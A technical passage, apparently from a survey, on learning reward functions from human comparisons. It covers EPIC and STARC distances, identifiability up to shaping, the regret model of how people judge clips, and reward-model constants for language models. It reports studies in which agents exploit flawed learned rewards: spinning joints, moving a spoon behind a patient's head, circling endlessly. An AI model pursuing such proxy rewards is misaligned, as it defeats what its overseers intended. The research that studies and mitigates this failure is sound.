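The EPIC row also depends on rewards for impossible moves, such as going from the park straight into the tunnel. The calculation above sets these to 0 in the original table. If a learned reward assigned 8 to that move, the row would become 0.84, 0.59, 0.34 and −0.41, although the rewards of all possible routes would stay the same. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection and proposes an alternative, DARD, that takes into account which moves the environment allows. Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves on purpose, because they may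 become possible elsewhere. But comparisons of possible trajectories provide no evidence about these moves, so their learned rewards come from the learning method and not from the person.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. They also prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other, relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC does not have this guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards from random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

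The way length was measured also mattered. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination of measures lowered EPIC's to 0.052. Estimating the distance from samples can also be unreliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between exactly opposite ones. The equivalent rewards probably appeared so far apart because the calculation adds up absolute values and so counts all noise as distance.

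### What each kind of answer determines

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues prove how far unlimited comparisons determine the reward for each step. They distinguish whole trajectories, which begin in a starting state, from *fragments*, which can begin in any state and have any length, including zero. Noisy answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β. The table lists what the comparisons leave undetermined.

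| Answers | Fragments | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Nothing | Shaping |
| Error-free | The unit, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | At least shaping and the unit |
| Choices between lotteries | – | Shaping and the unit |

Shaping here means using a potential that has the same value at every starting state. Comparisons of fragments also do not determine the rewards for impossible steps, and comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine the rewards for any step that the agent can never reach.

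Noisy comparisons of fragments determine every other reward because one of the fragments can be empty. An empty fragment has return 0, so how often a person picks a single step over an empty fragment determines that step's reward. With β = 1, a person would choose the robot's last step out of the park over an empty fragment 98.2% of the time under the original table and 88.1% of the time under the shaped one.

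This result depends on people being able to compare a single step with an empty fragment. If all the fragments have the same length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of their answers. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens under other limits on fragment length.

The environment determines how much we can learn from error-free answers about fragments. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.5. If γ = 0.5, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as taking the second action once. The person's indifference fixes the ratio between the two rewards, so only the unit remains free. In another environment, a single step earns a positive reward and every later step earns 0, so any positive value for that reward predicts the same answers.

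For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, the theorem identifies only some of the changes to the step rewards that leave every comparison the same. Shaping and changing the unit always do, but in some environments other changes do too, and the paper does not characterise them all. Choices between lotteries of trajectories leave only shaping and the unit undetermined, because they determine returns up to a zero and a unit. Skalse and colleagues prove that changing the zero of the returns corresponds exactly to shaping the step rewards, and changing the unit corresponds to multiplying them all by a positive number.

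### Why the noise must follow the right law

As with a fixed list of items, noise helps only if the error rate depends on the margin in a way the learner knows. If a person picked the worse trajectory 10% of the time whatever the margin, the learner could infer only the order of the trajectories from the percentages.

A learner that assumes Bradley–Terry noise would still convert each 90% preference rate into a margin of 2.20. Comparing three or more trajectories would reveal the mistake, because the margins would not add up, but with only two the learner could not detect that the margin is meaningless.

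The theorems also assume that β is known. If it is not, even noisy comparisons of fragments leave the unit free.

### When the ambiguity affects the best policy

Shaping lowers every policy's average return by the average potential of the starting states. Because this amount is the same for every policy, shaping preserves their whole ranking, and any shaped version of the reward can be used to find the best policy in a fixed environment. Noisy comparisons and choices between lotteries each provide enough information for this.

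Error-free comparisons give only the order of trajectories, which may not be enough to determine the robot's best choice when the environment involves chance. If a shortcut can lead to either a good or a bad trip, the order of the possible trips does not determine whether the shortcut is better on average than a safe route. Without chance, the order is enough, since the robot can choose the top-ranked trajectory.

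Finding the best policy usually requires much less than a reward that is correct up to shaping. The reward for entering the tunnel could drop from 1 to −100 without changing the robot's best route. The difference would matter if the park closed and the robot had to choose between the tunnel and a third route.

### Moving to a new environment

Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount, even when the effects of actions differ. They also proved that any other addition to the rewards changes the best policies for some combination of reward and environment.

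However, the discount has to stay the same. If we lower γ to 0.2, the original table gives the park a return of 0.8 and the tunnel 1, so the tunnel is better. The shaped table gives the park 1.4, so the park is still better. Rewards recovered up to shaping with one discount therefore may not work with another.

Random outcomes can create another ambiguity. Suppose a robot drops parcels onto a cart, where they land upright or on their side with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 for upright and 0 for sideways, while another gives −8 and 10. Both average 1, so they imply the same policies, and we cannot tell them apart from demonstrations of good behaviour. On a steadier cart, where 90% of parcels land upright, the averages differ, at 1.8 and −6.2.

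Skalse and colleagues prove that when data reveals only such averages, the learned reward could have any average wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of outcomes. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because each trajectory records how the parcel landed. With β = 1, a person with the first reward function prefers the upright outcome 88% of the time, and a person with the second almost never does.

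Some learners avoid the problem by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. This assumes that the person cares how the parcel lands only because it affects what happens afterwards.

Testing a learned reward in one environment can also hide errors. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions on a three-by-three grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When moves can slip, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although a test on the grid without slipping would show no difference.

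They also tested how well learned rewards transfer. A simulated point had to get around a wall, which was in a different place in the test maze. They trained new agents in both mazes and scored them by the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Reward used to train the agent | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
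| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from comparisons worked about as well as the true one in both mazes. The rewards learned from demonstrations failed in both, which does not show a problem with transfer in particular. A program with access to the true reward generated all the training data, so the experiment does not show how well a reward learned from human comparisons would transfer.

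The measured distance between two rewards depends on which states the researchers sample. They designed a reward called Mirage that matched the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.02 when they sampled random movements and practically zero when they sampled an expert's. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored about −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only when they sampled a mixture of expert and random movements. Comparisons have the same limitation, since they provide little information about states that the trajectories rarely visit.

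### How many questions are necessary

So far the number of answers has been unlimited. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, ask how few are enough. In their setting, each trajectory lasts H steps, rewards are not discounted, and each state-action pair has a separate reward at each step. With S states and A actions, this makes HSA rewards. The learner may build a trajectory from any sequence of states and actions.

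Assuming that a person's utility is a sum of step rewards makes the problem manageable. Take S = 5 states, A = 2 actions and H = 10 steps. There are 10 state–action pairs at each step, so the learner has 100 rewards to find. Without the assumption, the learner would have to show the person each of the 10¹⁰ possible trajectories at least once.

| Answers | Minimum number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
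| Error-free, all questions chosen in advance | HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 450 |
| Error-free, each question chosen after the last answer | Of the order of HSA·log₂(SA) | at least 220 |
| Exact choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry | H(SA − 1) | 90 |

The first two bounds come from having to rank the 10 state–action pairs at every step. If two of them are neighbours in the person's ranking, comparing each with the other eight does not show which of the two is better. When the questions are fixed in advance, any two could turn out to be neighbours, so the questions must cover all 45 combinations at each step.

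A learner that sees each answer before choosing the next question can sort the items instead of comparing every pair. If x beats y and y beats z, it can skip the comparison of x with z. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2,097,152 of them, so sorting needs at least 22 answers in the worst case, or 220 if the learner sorts ten items separately at each of ten steps.

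These numbers are minimums, and ranking each step separately may not be enough. Suppose the person prefers x to y at step 1 and u to v at step 2. These answers do not tell us whether the person prefers x followed by v or y followed by u, because that depends on which difference in reward is larger.

Exact probabilities avoid this difficulty because each one gives the size of a margin. A chain of 9 comparisons links all 10 state–action pairs at a step, so the 10 steps take 90 comparisons. These 90 margins are enough for the 100 unknown rewards because one constant per step remains free. Every trajectory includes exactly one state–action pair from each step, so adding 3 to all the rewards at step 4 raises every return by 3 and leaves every margin unchanged. Setting the average reward at each step to zero is therefore a harmless normalisation.

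Nobody can report an exact choice probability, so the learner has to estimate it from repeated answers. Asking each of the 90 questions 100 times takes 9,000 answers, and the standard error of each margin is still at least 0.2.

### What a missing question can cost

If the answers contain no errors, leaving out even one necessary question can be serious. Suppose the missing question concerns two trajectories that are neighbours in the person's ranking. The other answers then fit both possible orders. Drago and colleagues construct one reward function that gives the first trajectory almost 0 and the second almost the maximum, and another that does the reverse. Both fit all the remaining answers. They conclude that the worst-case error is as large as the whole range of rewards. (The nearest reward function with the opposite order can be only half as far away, but the learner has no reason to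 choose that one.)

This concerns what can be guaranteed, not the typical loss, since the two trajectories might be almost equally good, or the best policy might never involve either of them. Even an error-free comparison of the two would show only their order, not the size of the difference.

### Why near-even choices are most useful

When the answers are noisy, questions that people almost always answer the same way require many more repetitions than others. If a person picks one option 50% of the time and the learner estimates 51%, the inferred margin is off by only 0.04. If the true rate is 98.2% and the estimate is 99.2%, the inferred margin is 4.8 instead of 4.0. The logistic curve is almost flat at high margins, so a small error in the percentage becomes a large error in the reward.

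Drago and colleagues measure the quality of a set of questions by V, the lowest value of p(1 − p) among them, where p is the probability of picking the first option. V reaches its maximum of 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be picked in every question. Their upper bound on the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/V², so it is 200 times higher for a set that includes a question where one option is picked 98.2% of the time than for a set with the maximum V.

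The bound exaggerates the difference because it ignores that estimated percentages vary less when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. The usual standard error of a margin after n answers is 1/√[n·p(1 − p)], which implies 14 times as many answers, so near-even questions are still the best.

The ideal set compares each state–action pair with the next one in the person's ranking. If four state–action pairs have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, comparing neighbours gives margins of 1 and V = 0.20. A chain that compares 0 with 3, 3 with 1 and 1 with 2 also links all four, but its largest margin is 3 and V is 0.05.

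The ranking is unknown in advance, so Drago and colleagues propose an algorithm that first asks every question in turn. It drops the questions whose answers are clearly too one-sided for a good chain and ends this phase when the best remaining chain is close enough to ideal. It then repeats the questions in that chain until the estimates are precise.

In simulations with three states, three actions and five steps, the search for a chain took about 4,300 rounds with a strict stopping rule and 342 with a loose one. A round can include up to 36 questions for each step. When the researchers raised the maximum reward from 1 to 5, these rose to about 191,000 and 4,560 rounds, since larger rewards make choices more one-sided. The loose rule found chains that were almost as good. Policies based on the recovered rewards came within about 0.2% of the best possible return, even when the researchers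 allowed large errors in the rewards. The simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

This advice differs from the earlier finding that robots learn faster from questions people find easy because the two concern different goals. A confident answer quickly settles which option is better, which helps a learner that knows little. Measuring *how much* better requires questions that the person doesn't always answer the same way. Drago and colleagues find this requirement counterintuitive and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. If a person's near-even choices depend on something other than the margin, such as which option comes first, the questions that are most useful in theory may give the least reliable answers.

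### Why the two analyses leave different things free

According to Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave one potential per state undetermined. Drago and colleagues instead find one undetermined constant per time step. Both results are correct, because the papers make different assumptions about rewards and trajectories.

Skalse and colleagues use the same reward function at every step. We cannot add 3 to the rewards at step 4 alone, since the same state and action must earn the same reward at step 5. Drago and colleagues allow this change because they give each step its own rewards.

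Skalse and colleagues also allow only trajectories that can actually happen, while Drago and colleagues allow any sequence. In the delivery example, that includes an impossible trip in which the robot enters the park on its first step and leaves the tunnel on its second. This trip has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 under the original table and 1 under the shaped table. The real tunnel route has a return of 1 under both. With β = 1, the original table predicts that a person picks the real route over the impossible trip 73.1% of the time, and the shaped table predicts 50%. The impossible trip reveals the park's potential because it includes the gain for entering the park but not the loss for leaving it.

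If Drago and colleagues allowed only possible trajectories, potential shaping would again make the reward ambiguous. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a reward for each state and action can include the shaping term from any potential. With a separate reward for each step, the potential of a state could also change over time. Each state would then have a free number at each step, which no set of 90 questions could determine.

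Drago and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the learner can construct any trajectory. The resulting trajectories can be hard for a person to judge. Someone who watches a robot vanish from a park and reappear in a tunnel may react to the jump itself, and their answer would then not reflect the sum of the step rewards.

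## Comparing short clips: total reward or regret

Whole trajectories can take a long time to watch, so many reward-learning methods use short clips instead. A clip often stops before the outcome is clear, so these methods rely on an assumption about how people judge unfinished behaviour. The two main assumptions are that people judge a clip by its total reward, and that they judge it by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. The same answers can imply different rewards depending on which assumption is used.

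### Learning from clips of one or two seconds

The clip method became widely known through Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or skipped the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds. A neural network assigned a reward r̂ to every step, and the clip totals entered the Bradley–Terry formula:

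P(A over B) = σ(Σr̂ over the steps of A − Σr̂ over the steps of B).

Meanwhile, an agent learned from the predicted rewards, and its latest behaviour supplied the next clips. With 700 answers, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, an agent trained on 5,500 human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

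The researchers estimate that using short clips took about a hundred times as many comparisons as the methods of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because those methods showed people whole trajectories.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the margin. Predicted choice rates then lie between 5% and 95%, and a rate of 90% implies a margin of 2.83 instead of 2.20. They did not explain why they chose 10%. Estimating this share from the data did not improve the fit in a later study of 1,812 human answers, described below.

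### Fixing the mean and spread of the rewards

Before training the agent, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have mean zero and a constant standard deviation. They noted that the comparisons do not determine the position of the rewards. Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length.

With β fixed at 1, the choice rates do determine the spread of the rewards. But the rescaling happened after the network had fitted the answers, so unlike a cap on the length of a robot's weights, it did not restrict the choice rates that the network could predict. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

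Fixing the mean reward is harmless only if all episodes (complete runs of a task) last equally long. Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each step on a road and −2 for each step on bricks, and the episode ends when the van arrives at its destination. If the clips contain equally many road and brick steps, the average reward is −1.5, and setting the mean to zero adds 1.5 to every step.

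| Constant added | Road step | Brick step | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | Drive to the destination |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Drive to the destination |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Circle on the road for ever |

All three rewards predict the same answers about clips of equal length. If every episode instead lasted exactly 100 steps, the constant 1.5 would add 150 to every return and the best behaviour would stay the same.

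Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings, though they gave another reason for doing so. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task that no person has taught it. In the robotics tasks, they therefore replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests instead giving every step after the episode ends a reward of zero and including clips in which the episode ends early. Suppose one clip shows three road steps and another shows one road step, arrival and two idle steps. With the original rewards, the totals are −3 and −1, so a person picks the early arrival 88.1% of the time. With 1.5 added to each driving step, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, and the predicted rate is 26.9%. Because the rates differ, the answers can determine the constant.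 As with the commuter's time at work, this works only if time after the end counts as zero. Someone who expects the van to start another profitable delivery may value that time more highly.

### Judging a clip by its regret

Some answers in the 2017 experiments suggested that people judge a clip by more than its total reward. In Enduro, a racing game, contractors favoured any progress towards passing another car. An agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained with a comparable algorithm directly on the game's score.

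W. Bradley Knox and five co-authors proposed a model that takes such progress into account in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Let V*(s) be the best average return available from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the best average return available after taking action a there. The *regret* of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is what the action costs compared with the best one. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and

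P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

If actions have no random effects and there is no discounting, the values of the states in between cancel, and

regret = V*(first state) − [clip total + V*(last state)].

Suppose the van is five road steps from its destination, so its best available return is −5. Here are three two-step clips:

| Clip | Total | Best return from the last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
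| A: towards the destination | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| B: away from it | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| C: away from it, collecting a coin worth 1 | −1 | −7 | 3 |

If people judge by totals, they split evenly between A and B and pick C over A 73.1% of the time. If they judge by regret, they pick A over B 98.2% of the time and A over C 95.3% of the time.

The two models agree when actions have no random effects and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The disagreement therefore comes from cutting trajectories short.

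Total reward and regret also differ in whether they include luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high total reward, but it may still have been a bad decision. Regret compares actions by their average consequences, so it ignores luck. Using regret to explain people's choices assumes that they can recognise a good decision even when it turns out badly.

### What unlimited answers reveal

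Knox and his co-authors call a model of choice identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length reveal which policies are best. This is less than recovering the reward itself. Their proof for regret has four steps:

1. A clip's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal, and positive otherwise.
2. People pick the clip with lower regret more than half the time, so the clips that never lose a majority are exactly the optimal ones.
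3. The actions in those clips are the optimal actions in each state, which determine the best policies.
4. Any reward that predicts the same answers has the same unbeaten clips, and therefore the same best policies.

The proof does not depend on the shape or size of the noise, and it also works for error-free answers. The learner does not need to know the discount factor in advance, but it needs clips that cover every state and action, and a person who can tell optimal actions from suboptimal ones.

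Regret still leaves many rewards indistinguishable. Potential shaping changes V* and Q* by the same amount in each state, so it never changes a clip's regret, but it never changes the best policies either. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does affect regret when episodes can end early. With 1.5 added to every step and a slight discount, the van does equally well after either clip by circling on the road. Both clips then have zero regret, and the predicted preference for clip A falls from 98.2% to 50%.

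Clip totals can fail to reveal the best policy. When episodes vary in length, the best policy can depend on the unknown constant, which noise in the answers does not reveal. When clips last a single step, the answers contain no information about γ, because discounting has no effect within one step, but γ may determine which policy is best.

The third is error-free answers. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. People who judge by total reward give the same ranking in both cases, with a win above safety and safety above a loss. People who judge by regret prefer both outcomes of the gamble to safety when the prize is 11, and safety to both when it is 9, so their answers reveal the better action.

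Comparing clips by total reward can also fail to show which behaviour is better when the environment is deterministic and the comparisons contain no errors. Suppose ending an episode immediately gives a reward of −10, while a detour takes two steps with a reward of −3 each. The detour is better, but it would be worse if each step gave −7. Single-step clips rank a detour step above ending the episode in both cases, because −3 and −7 are both greater than −10. The proof extends this example to clips of any fixed length by making the detour one step longer than the clip.

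The comparison favours regret partly because the only criterion is whether the best policies can be identified. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of clips' total rewards can determine the reward for every possible step if the clips vary in length and the learner knows the noise distribution.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and his co-authors recruited 143 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which model describes people better. Participants learned to drive a van on a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 on road and $2 on brick, while coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

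The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers. The researchers estimated the best scale for each model separately, so neither model could do worse merely because its unit was wrong.

| Model | Loss on new answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
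|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Clip total | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the answers, and the last column converts it into a percentage, the geometric mean of those probabilities. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary clips. A separate check supports the main idea, since among pairs with the same difference in totals, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

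The weighted mixture estimates how much weight people give each part of the regret formula. With the weight on the clip total set to 1, the value of the last state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the first state had a weight of −0.53. These two weights would be 1 and −1 if people judged by regret, and both would be 0 if they judged by clip totals. People therefore looked ahead almost as much as regret assumes, but corrected only about half as much for how good the starting position was. As a result, a clip gets some credit for starting in a good position, even if the van then drives badly.

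### How well the learned rewards worked

The researchers also trained policies on rewards learned from the answers. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 means acting at random and 1 means acting optimally, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. With at least 181 answers, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the total reward model.

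That comparison includes clips added to help the total-reward model. When the researchers left out clips that ended early, the total-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999. This failure is little evidence about human psychology, because it comes from the undetermined constant in the reward per step, which clips that end early help to determine.

In 100 randomly generated tasks, each model learned from simulated people who followed it exactly. After 10 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies in 66 tasks and the total-reward model in 52. After 3,000 answers, the numbers were 96 and 91. In a further test, each model learned from simulated people who followed the other model. Assuming total reward when people judged by regret did less damage than assuming regret when they judged by total reward, so total reward may be the safer assumption when nobody knows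 how people judge.

### The cost of computing regret

Calculating a clip's total reward requires only the rewards inside the clip, while calculating its regret also requires V* and Q*, which depend on the reward the learner is trying to find. Whenever the learner revises that reward, the best policy may change too.

To avoid solving the whole task again at each revision, Knox and his co-authors prepared 70 policies for the van and computed how much of each reward feature each policy would collect from every state. They could then quickly estimate V* for any candidate reward from the policies that did best. This was still slower than using totals, and the loss fluctuated during training. The reward had only six features, and it is hard to know which policies to prepare for a more complex task.

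*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) removes this step by learning a policy directly. In a version of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness, the negative regret of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it. A clip's score is then the sum of these logarithms, so the learner needs neither a reward function nor an estimate of V*. Because the probabilities of the actions in each state must sum to one, this method also leaves no constant free. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this idea.

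*SP3O* (2026) instead proposes a model between total reward and regret. It allows for people who imagine what will follow a clip, but makes fewer assumptions about them than the regret model does. The weights from the van study give some reason to look for such a compromise.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the fitted "reward" for a step is its negative regret, known as the *optimal advantage*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, investigated what happens when an agent then trains on it.

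If the advantages are fitted perfectly, an agent can use them as rewards and still learn the best behaviour. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest possible return is 0, and an agent gets it by always taking the best action. This holds for any discount factor. Learning is also easier, because each step's advantage already accounts for the long-term consequences. In the experiments, agents learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward.

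Fitting totals to clips of equal length still doesn't determine the constant added to every step. If the van drives one step away and one step back, the advantages are −2 and 0, which add up to the same −2 as the true rewards. A constant above 1 per step gives this loop a positive total, so the van keeps repeating it and never delivers. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found 75 in which training on the advantages and choosing the action with the highest advantage led to different results. In 73 of them, the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which method did better.

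Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant to all the advantages does not change which is highest. Another option is to subtract the highest value in each state from all the values there. This is harmless if people judge by regret, but it can change the best route if they judge by total reward. The parcel robot from the previous section earns 0 and then 4 through the park, or 1 and then 0 through the tunnel. The subtraction turns these into −1 and 0 for the park and 0 and 0 for the tunnel, so the robot wrongly takes the tunnel. Knox and colleagues therefore advise against the subtraction. They prefer to include clips that continue after the end of the task with zero reward, which moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

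### Steering people towards a model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in similar driving games: showing people each clip's total reward or regret, training them to calculate one of the two, and changing the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

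| Change | Target | People in target group | Answers closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Total | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Total | 10 | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Total | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
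| New question | Total | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | No clear effect | Yes |

People taught to judge clips by total reward did so more consistently in the game they had trained on, but the reward learned from their answers got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of totals. Even consistent answers can omit information that the learner needs.

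Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because it was tiring. But untrained people in that game followed regret more closely than trained people followed total reward. Most groups were small, and the researchers judged the improvement in the rewards by eye from graphs.

They also tried new questions in a game with random teleportation, where a decision can be good but unlucky. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count luck as well as the value of the first and last states, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which ignores luck. A model of choice therefore has to include the wording of the question, and the effect of that wording needs testing.

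### When accurate comparisons teach the wrong reward

Even with the right model of choice, a learned reward can depend on the wrong features. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward and trained a neural network on them, using each trajectory's total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

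| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | What the learned reward wrongly favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Fast-spinning joints |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Moving the spoon behind the head |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Turning two arm joints |

The feeding robot learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two distances are equal. The learned reward therefore ranks spoons 20, 10 and 0 cm in front of the mouth correctly. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth has a signed distance of −10 cm, so the learned reward ranks it above the other three.

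In the reaching task, high joint speed was only slightly correlated with success in the training data. But the agent could move its joints far faster than anything in that data, so a small error in the learned reward function gave it a large reward. The agent's spinning scored 45.0 under that function, while the successful agent's behaviour scored 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the training algorithm.

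Low comparison error did not prevent this because the test comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training data, and the agent then sought out behaviour that neither set contained. In one experiment with noisy answers, rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards learned from less data, which had 98.5% accuracy. Rewards learned from noisy answers were also closer to the true reward in EPIC distance than those learned from perfect answers when measured on the training trajectories, but further away on the trajectories that the agents went on to produce.

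Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant features greatly helped the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, whose error involved a relevant feature. Hiding the food from the network, however, cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

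Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in the game Pong. When they collected all comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons of the agent's new behaviour during training.

### Features that always occur together

More answers of the same kind cannot help if two features never vary separately. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up large boxes. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one blue. Suppose both features differ by one unit:

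| Weight on size | Weight on redness | Picks large red over small blue | Picks large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

All three sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. A penalty on squared weights would select the middle row, but only by assuming that size and colour matter equally. One comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would give the learner much more information.

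Hwang and colleagues ask people for a short reason instead, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's representation of trajectories, and training makes the preference depend mainly on that direction. This improved the accuracy of the learned reward by up to 1.5 times when the colours were swapped, and the performance of policies in new tasks by up to 2 times. The method relies on people giving the real reason for their choice.

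The same problem can arise when people choose what they compare. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies data in which users write a request and then pick the better of two responses. If people who make one kind of request also tend to judge by one standard, the learner may mistake the effect of the standard for an effect of the request. Showing the same pairs to people with different standards would separate the two effects.

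## Reward models for language models: a free constant for every prompt

People who train a language model collect comparisons on thousands of unrelated requests, called *prompts*. The usual question is which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A *reward model* learns from the answers. It is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula with β fixed at 1:

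P(A over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Now add any function b(x) of the prompt to the reward. The margin becomes

[r(x, A) + b(x)] − [r(x, B) + b(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so no prediction changes. Nobody compares a response to one prompt with a response to another, so every prompt has its own free constant, like a group of items that never meets the rest of the list. (In the language of potential shaping, the prompt is the starting state.) Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, advise either imposing a normalisation or reading the reward model only for the comparisons and rankings it implies.

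### Thresholds and averages

Suppose the two responses to one prompt have rewards of 0 and 2, and the two responses to another have rewards of 5 and 7. People pick the better response 88.1% of the time for both prompts. The same data fit every row of this table:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Responses scoring above 4 | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 5, 7 | Both for the second prompt | 3.5 |
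| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | None | 1 |
| 5, 7 | 5, 7 | All four | 6 |

A developer who keeps only responses that score above 4 as training examples would keep two, none or all of them, depending on constants that the comparisons do not determine.

Average rewards across prompts can be used to compare two language models if both answer the same prompts, because the constants then add the same amount to both averages. If the models answer different prompts, the difference between their averages is not meaningful. In the first row, a model that answers only the second prompt, and answers it badly, scores 5, while a model that answers only the first prompt, and answers it well, scores 2.

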